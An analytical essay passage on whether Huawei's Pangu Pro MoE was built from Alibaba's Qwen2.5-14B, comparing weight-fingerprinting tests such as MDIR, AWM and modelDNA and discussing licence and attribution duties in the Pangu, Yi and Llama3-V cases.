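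The MDIR result makes it likely that Huawei did not train Pangu Pro MoE from scratch. It is much stronger evidence than the 0.927 correlation, and the objections about smooth curves and small comparison groups don't apply to it. Other researchers can check it without Huawei's help, since the calculation needs only the two models' published embeddings and runs on modest hardware. The test can't show which model came first, but Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in 2024, before Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE. It also can't show which of several related models is the closest relative, so Huawei could have started from a descendant of Qwen2.5-14B rather than from Qwen2.5-14B itself.

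### Other tests on weights

Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, also tested Pangu. A weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others, and their method uses one number to describe how uneven this stretching is. They rank a model's layers by that number and check whether another model's layers fall in the same order. For Pangu they averaged over the experts, and they compared it with six candidate source models:

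| Model compared with Pangu Pro MoE | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.91 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-14B | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 0.84 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.30 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.07 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.04 |

The order is what one would expect if Huawei had started from Qwen2.5-14B, since the next two models are its close relatives. The score of 0.91 is weaker evidence by itself, because Meta's original LLaMA-7B and its Llama-2-7B scored 0.92 on the same measure, and the paper counts those two as unrelated. The paper also describes Pangu as derived from Qwen2.5-14B before giving the result, so the researchers were using Pangu to test their method rather than investigating Pangu's origin.

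*Ghost in the Transformer*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, describes another test based on how matrices stretch their inputs. The test had similar trouble in the same comparison. It gave LLaMA-7B and Llama-2-7B a similarity score of 0.94, but gave Llama-2-7B and a Chinese-language model built from it only 0.80. Such scores are useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, but a high score is not enough to show copying.

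Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, designed a test to work even after upcycling and long further training. It matches up the layers of two models and compares their attention weights directly. In their experiments, all 27 unrelated pairs scored below 0.01, and all 20 models with a known parent scored at least 0.997. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8×7B, a mixture-of-experts model from the same company, scored 0.67, as might be expected if Mistral had upcycled one into the other. An AWM score for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B would be a useful check on the MDIR result because it would come from attention weights instead of embeddings.

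Some tests can also show which parts of a model came from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* includes one that compares the signals inside two models, and it identified the layers that Mistral-7B and StripedHyena-7B share. Such a test could help show whether only Pangu's attention layers came from Qwen or its experts did too. The anonymous account from inside Huawei and HonestAGI's paper both imply that the experts did.

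### Tests on outputs alone

Researchers can't run any of these tests on a model whose developer sells access but keeps the weights private. They can only ask it questions, as the people who investigated Llama3-V did with the bamboo slips. That test worked because almost nobody else had the data. Ordinary questions are much less reliable. Zhang and colleagues compared several models with Llama-2-7B, using the models' outputs on a fixed set of 300 questions as well as their own measure of the weights:

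| Model compared with Llama-2-7B | Built from it? | Similarity of outputs | Similarity of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-v1.5 | Yes | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | Yes | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| LLaMA-7B | No | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | No | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 0.00 | 0.66 |

A comparison of outputs alone would suggest that LLaMA-7B is a near-copy, though it is unrelated, and would miss that the Chinese model is a real descendant. Training a model further in another language changes its answers far more than its weights. Comparing outputs also commonly makes unrelated models look related, because separately trained models often give nearly the same answers to open-ended questions, as Zhang and Goldstein point out.

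A comparison of weights will miss distillation, though a model's outputs can reveal it. So a match between the weights of Pangu and Qwen is evidence specifically of copied weights, and the lack of a match would not have shown that Huawei took nothing from Alibaba.

### The cost of a false accusation

A test that is right 99% of the time may still do a lot of harm if people run it on every model they can find. According to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. A false alarm for one in every thousand would mean about 2,900 false accusations. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore built their tool, also called modelDNA, on the principle that a false accusation is worse than a missed copy.

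The tool reads a small sample of a model's weights and compares it with 37 well-known base models. It combines four kinds of evidence, including HonestAGI's curves, into one probability. It reports a match only at 0.90 or above, and describes anything from 0.50 to 0.90 as suggestive but not conclusive. If the tool can't compute one kind of evidence, it fills in the average value for unrelated models, so that missing evidence doesn't count towards a match. Even when the result is positive, it describes the weights only as "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model. It shows every score beside the scores of unrelated pairs, because Bin Adil and Aamir thought people had spent days arguing over HonestAGI's 0.927 without that context.

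In tests, the tool identified the right parent for all 13 models whose developers had documented one, and it raised no false alarms on 107 pairs with no shared origin. The lowest score for a true match was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66. This is a good result, but 107 pairs are not many. A tool with a false-alarm rate of nearly 3% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising no false alarms on that many pairs.

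The caution also makes modelDNA miss some real copies. The South Korean company Upstage openly made SOLAR-10.7B by stacking two overlapping sets of layers from Mistral-7B, but modelDNA reported no match because the numbers of layers differed. MDIR correctly identified SOLAR's layers as Mistral's first 24 followed by its last 24.

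## What licences require and what custom expects

Alibaba lets people build on Qwen2.5-14B, so even if a perfect comparison of weights showed that Huawei built Pangu Pro MoE from it, that would not show that Huawei did anything wrong. A developer who uses someone else's work has to follow its licence, and other developers expect it to credit that work even where no licence requires it. Developers should also be truthful when they describe how they trained a model, a duty they have to readers and customers as much as to the people whose work they used.

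A developer can meet one of these duties and fail another. Reflection-70B's developer marketed it in September 2024 as a breakthrough fine-tune, which made clear that it was built on another model. But Bin Adil and Aamir recount that users compared the weights and found that the claims about the model did not hold up. A company can also train a model from scratch, say so truthfully, and still breach a licence by deleting the copyright notice from one borrowed file of code.

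### Did Meta's licence cover Yi?

Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 2 instead of using a standard open-source one, and two of the licence's terms worried people in the discussion under ehartford's post. One bars developers from using the "Llama Materials" or their outputs "to improve any other large language model", except Llama 2 and its derivatives. The other requires any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released Llama 2 to ask Meta for a separate licence.

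The dispute was mostly about what counts as Llama Materials. Meta's definition includes "software and algorithms" and lists the code that defines and runs the model alongside the trained weights. One commenter concluded that 01.AI would have a licensing problem either way, because once it restored the Llama names, people would run Yi with Llama's code. If that made Yi a derivative of Llama, 01.AI would have to pass on the 700-million-user rule and give up its claim to be Yi's sole owner. If it didn't, 01.AI would be using Llama's code to improve a different language model, which Meta forbids.

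Hartford thought this was wrong. He wrote that the licence applied to Llama's trained weights, not to the architecture, which Meta had openly published. He compared the architecture to OpenAI's programming interface. Many companies offer services that accept requests in OpenAI's format, and this doesn't put them under OpenAI's terms.

Hartford's summary of the licence was too narrow, because the definition also covers code, though only code that Meta distributed from its download page. A commenter speaking for Hugging Face pointed out that transformers, the company's widely used library for running models, has its own version of the Llama code. Hugging Face had made sure when it added Llama that Meta's licence would not apply to this version, and renaming two layers to fit it would not bring Yi under the licence. People could therefore run Yi in Llama format without using Meta's code, which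 answers the argument about the trap.

The word "algorithms" probably does not cover Llama's architecture itself, because copyright protects the way someone has written a program and not the method behind it. Meta also had not invented the main parts of that architecture.

A licence can also bind people as a contract, which supports a better argument against 01.AI. Anyone who downloads Llama 2 from Meta agrees to its terms, and 01.AI told the South China Morning Post that it had wanted to "fully test" the Llama model. If its engineers ran Llama 2 itself and used the results to improve Yi, Meta could argue that they had used Llama Materials to improve another language model, even though Yi contained no Llama weights. There is no public evidence that they did this, and Meta does not appear to have complained. The 700-million-user rule did not affect 01.AI, a new company with far fewer users.

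01.AI first released Yi under its own licence, in which it claimed sole ownership of the models. It updated that licence to version 2.1 on 23 November 2023 and later switched to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. The model's Hugging Face page, *Yi-34B*, now lists Apache 2.0 and shows that 01.AI uploaded the weights again with the label "compatible with Llama".

In its readme, *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*, 01.AI now thanks the Transformer and Llama communities for reducing the work of building a model from scratch, though no licence obliged it to. It also asks anyone who makes a derivative of Yi to include a sentence naming the Yi model they started from.

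### What Llama3-V owed to OpenBMB

In May 2024 OpenBMB released the code of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 under Apache 2.0 and the weights under its own General Model License Agreement. The agreement's full title also includes "Source Notes", "Publicity Restrictions" and "Commercial License". Academic researchers could use the weights freely. Companies had to get written authorisation or register for free commercial use.

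The Llama3-V team could therefore have done most of what it did with OpenBMB's permission. It could have downloaded the weights, altered them and released the result for research as a variant of MiniCPM, but it presented the model as its own. "Source Notes" in the agreement's title evidently refers to naming the source, so releasing MiniCPM's weights without attribution would breach the agreement. Apache 2.0 allowed the team to rename variables in the code, provided it kept OpenBMB's notices and marked the files as changed.

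The team also announced that it had trained the model for less than $500. If the weights were MiniCPM's with a little noise added, that claim was false, regardless of any conditions OpenBMB had put on their use.

Both models also came under Meta's licence for Llama 3, which requires developers who release a model built on Llama 3 to put "Llama 3" at the beginning of its name. Llama3-V at least roughly complied. MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 has the words in the middle of its name, though OpenBMB had been open about building it on Llama 3.

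### What Alibaba asks of people who build on Qwen

Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0. According to KittyhawkAI's *License summary*, the smaller Qwen2.5 models use this licence, while the 72-billion-parameter version has a separate Qwen License with a clause for services with 100 million monthly users. IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026) found that several companies release permissively licensed and restricted models in the same family on the same day, so developers have to check the licence of the exact model they download.

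Under Apache 2.0, a developer who distributes the original work or a derivative has to:

- give recipients a copy of the licence;
- put a prominent notice in any file it has changed, stating that it changed it;
- keep the copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices from the source form of the original, except those that no longer apply to any part of the new work;
- pass on the attribution text in the original's NOTICE file, if there is one.

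These duties are light. A developer may keep its training data secret, charge for the new model and put different licence terms on the derivative as a whole, as long as it meets the conditions above. It doesn't have to name Qwen in a research paper or an advertisement. Apache 2.0 gives no general right to use Alibaba's trademarks, but it makes an exception for describing where a work came from, so the licence would allow a developer to write "built from Qwen2.5-14B".

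DeepSeek did almost exactly that in January 2025, when it fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on answers from its own R1 model and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The name includes the parent model, and there was no row about where the weights had come from.

### If Huawei built Pangu from Qwen

Suppose that Huawei did start from Qwen2.5-14B, which it denies. Most of the work would have been lawful:

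| What Huawei would have done | How it stands |
|---|---|
| Turned Qwen2.5-14B into a mixture of experts and trained it further | Allowed |
| Replaced the tokenizer | Allowed |
| Released the result under Huawei's own licence | Allowed if Huawei also met the Apache 2.0 conditions |
| Released the weights without a copy of Apache 2.0 or the required notices | Breach of the licence |
| Left Qwen out of the technical report as the source of the weights | Allowed, but a failure to give credit |
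| Trained on bad data to hide traces of Qwen, as the anonymous writer alleged | Allowed by the licence, but deceptive |
| Told the public that it had trained the model from scratch | Outside the licence, but false |

Any breach would thus consist of missing paperwork that Huawei could easily have supplied. The Qwen copyright line that zhangxinyue reported helps Huawei only with the code, because a notice in a program file does not identify the source of the weights next to it. Huawei could answer that a weights file is just numbers and contains no notices to keep, but it would still have had to supply a copy of Apache 2.0 and mark the files it had changed.

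Alibaba might also have trouble enforcing the licence on the weights. Apache 2.0 mainly gives permission to use copyrighted work, and it is unclear whether weights qualify for copyright, since they are computed by a training program rather than written by a person. A SwanLab guide for developers compares two licences written for models. The OpenAtom Model License grants rights under copyright, with a catch-all for other intellectual property rights, while OpenMDW covers copyright, datasets and trade secrets. Covering several kinds of right makes sense when drafters can't be sure which one protects the weights.

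The false claim would matter much more than the paperwork. Huawei presented Pangu Pro MoE as proof that a developer could train a strong model entirely on Ascend chips. A model that began with Alibaba's trained weights would be much weaker proof, and Huawei would have misled anyone who relied on it when choosing chips. Those customers might have a complaint under advertising or unfair competition law. Alibaba's licence would not help them, and Huawei could not defend the claim by showing that it had followed the licence.

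Huawei would have to give notices for the open-source code it used even if HonestAGI is wrong and Huawei's account of its training is entirely true. According to Zhang, Noah's Ark Lab says it gave them.

### Huawei's own terms

Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE under its own Pangu Model License Agreement. Huawei says in the model's readme, ascend-tribe's *盘古 Pro MoE*, that the agreement is meant to permit use and promote the further development of AI. Commenters on buyucu's *Huawei releases an open weight model trained on Huawei Ascend GPUs*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, said that the licence bans using or installing the model in the European Union, and some guessed that Huawei wanted to avoid the EU's AI Act.

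If they are right about the ban, a researcher in Europe who installs Pangu to investigate its origins might breach Huawei's licence. Apache 2.0 would let Huawei add such a restriction to a derivative of Qwen, though Europeans could still use Qwen2.5-14B itself.

Huawei has also published two figures for the size of its pre-training data, 15 trillion tokens in the readme and 13 trillion in the Pangu Team's technical report. The figures may cover different things, and the gap is not evidence of copying, but a developer under suspicion ought to explain such a difference.

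The readme for a later Huawei model, *openPangu-R-72B-2512*, is more detailed. In it, Huawei lists the number of layers, experts and attention heads, and says it used 24 trillion tokens of pre-training data and trained the model on Ascend. It does not say whether training began from random weights. Huawei released the model under version 1.0 of an openPangu licence, which it describes as "intended to be used permissively".

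### What developers expect of one another

Developers can name a model's parent on Hugging Face in a field called base_model on the model's page. The field is optional, and Hugging Face does not verify it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite work by Horwitz and colleagues, who mapped the family relationships among models on the site and found that more than 60% documented no parent. Horwitz's team had to inspect the largest groups of related models by hand to fill in missing entries. Hugging Face has asked volunteers to propose corrections to other people's pages.

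That figure shows that the custom of giving credit is weaker in practice than the anger over Yi and Llama3-V suggests. People seem to demand credit mainly when a model attracts attention or its developer takes credit for building it. The figure doesn't mean that 60% of developers are hiding something, since some of the models may have no parent and many people who upload an experiment probably never think about the field.

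Bin Adil and Aamir apply a similar distinction in modelDNA. The tool flags a model as inconsistent only if the developer has made an explicit claim about its origin and the weights contradict that claim at high confidence. They treat an empty base_model field as missing information. This seems a fair rule for people as well. A hobbyist who leaves the field blank is careless at worst. But Huawei made a specific public claim about how it trained Pangu Pro MoE, so it is reasonable to ask it for the records that would support that claim.
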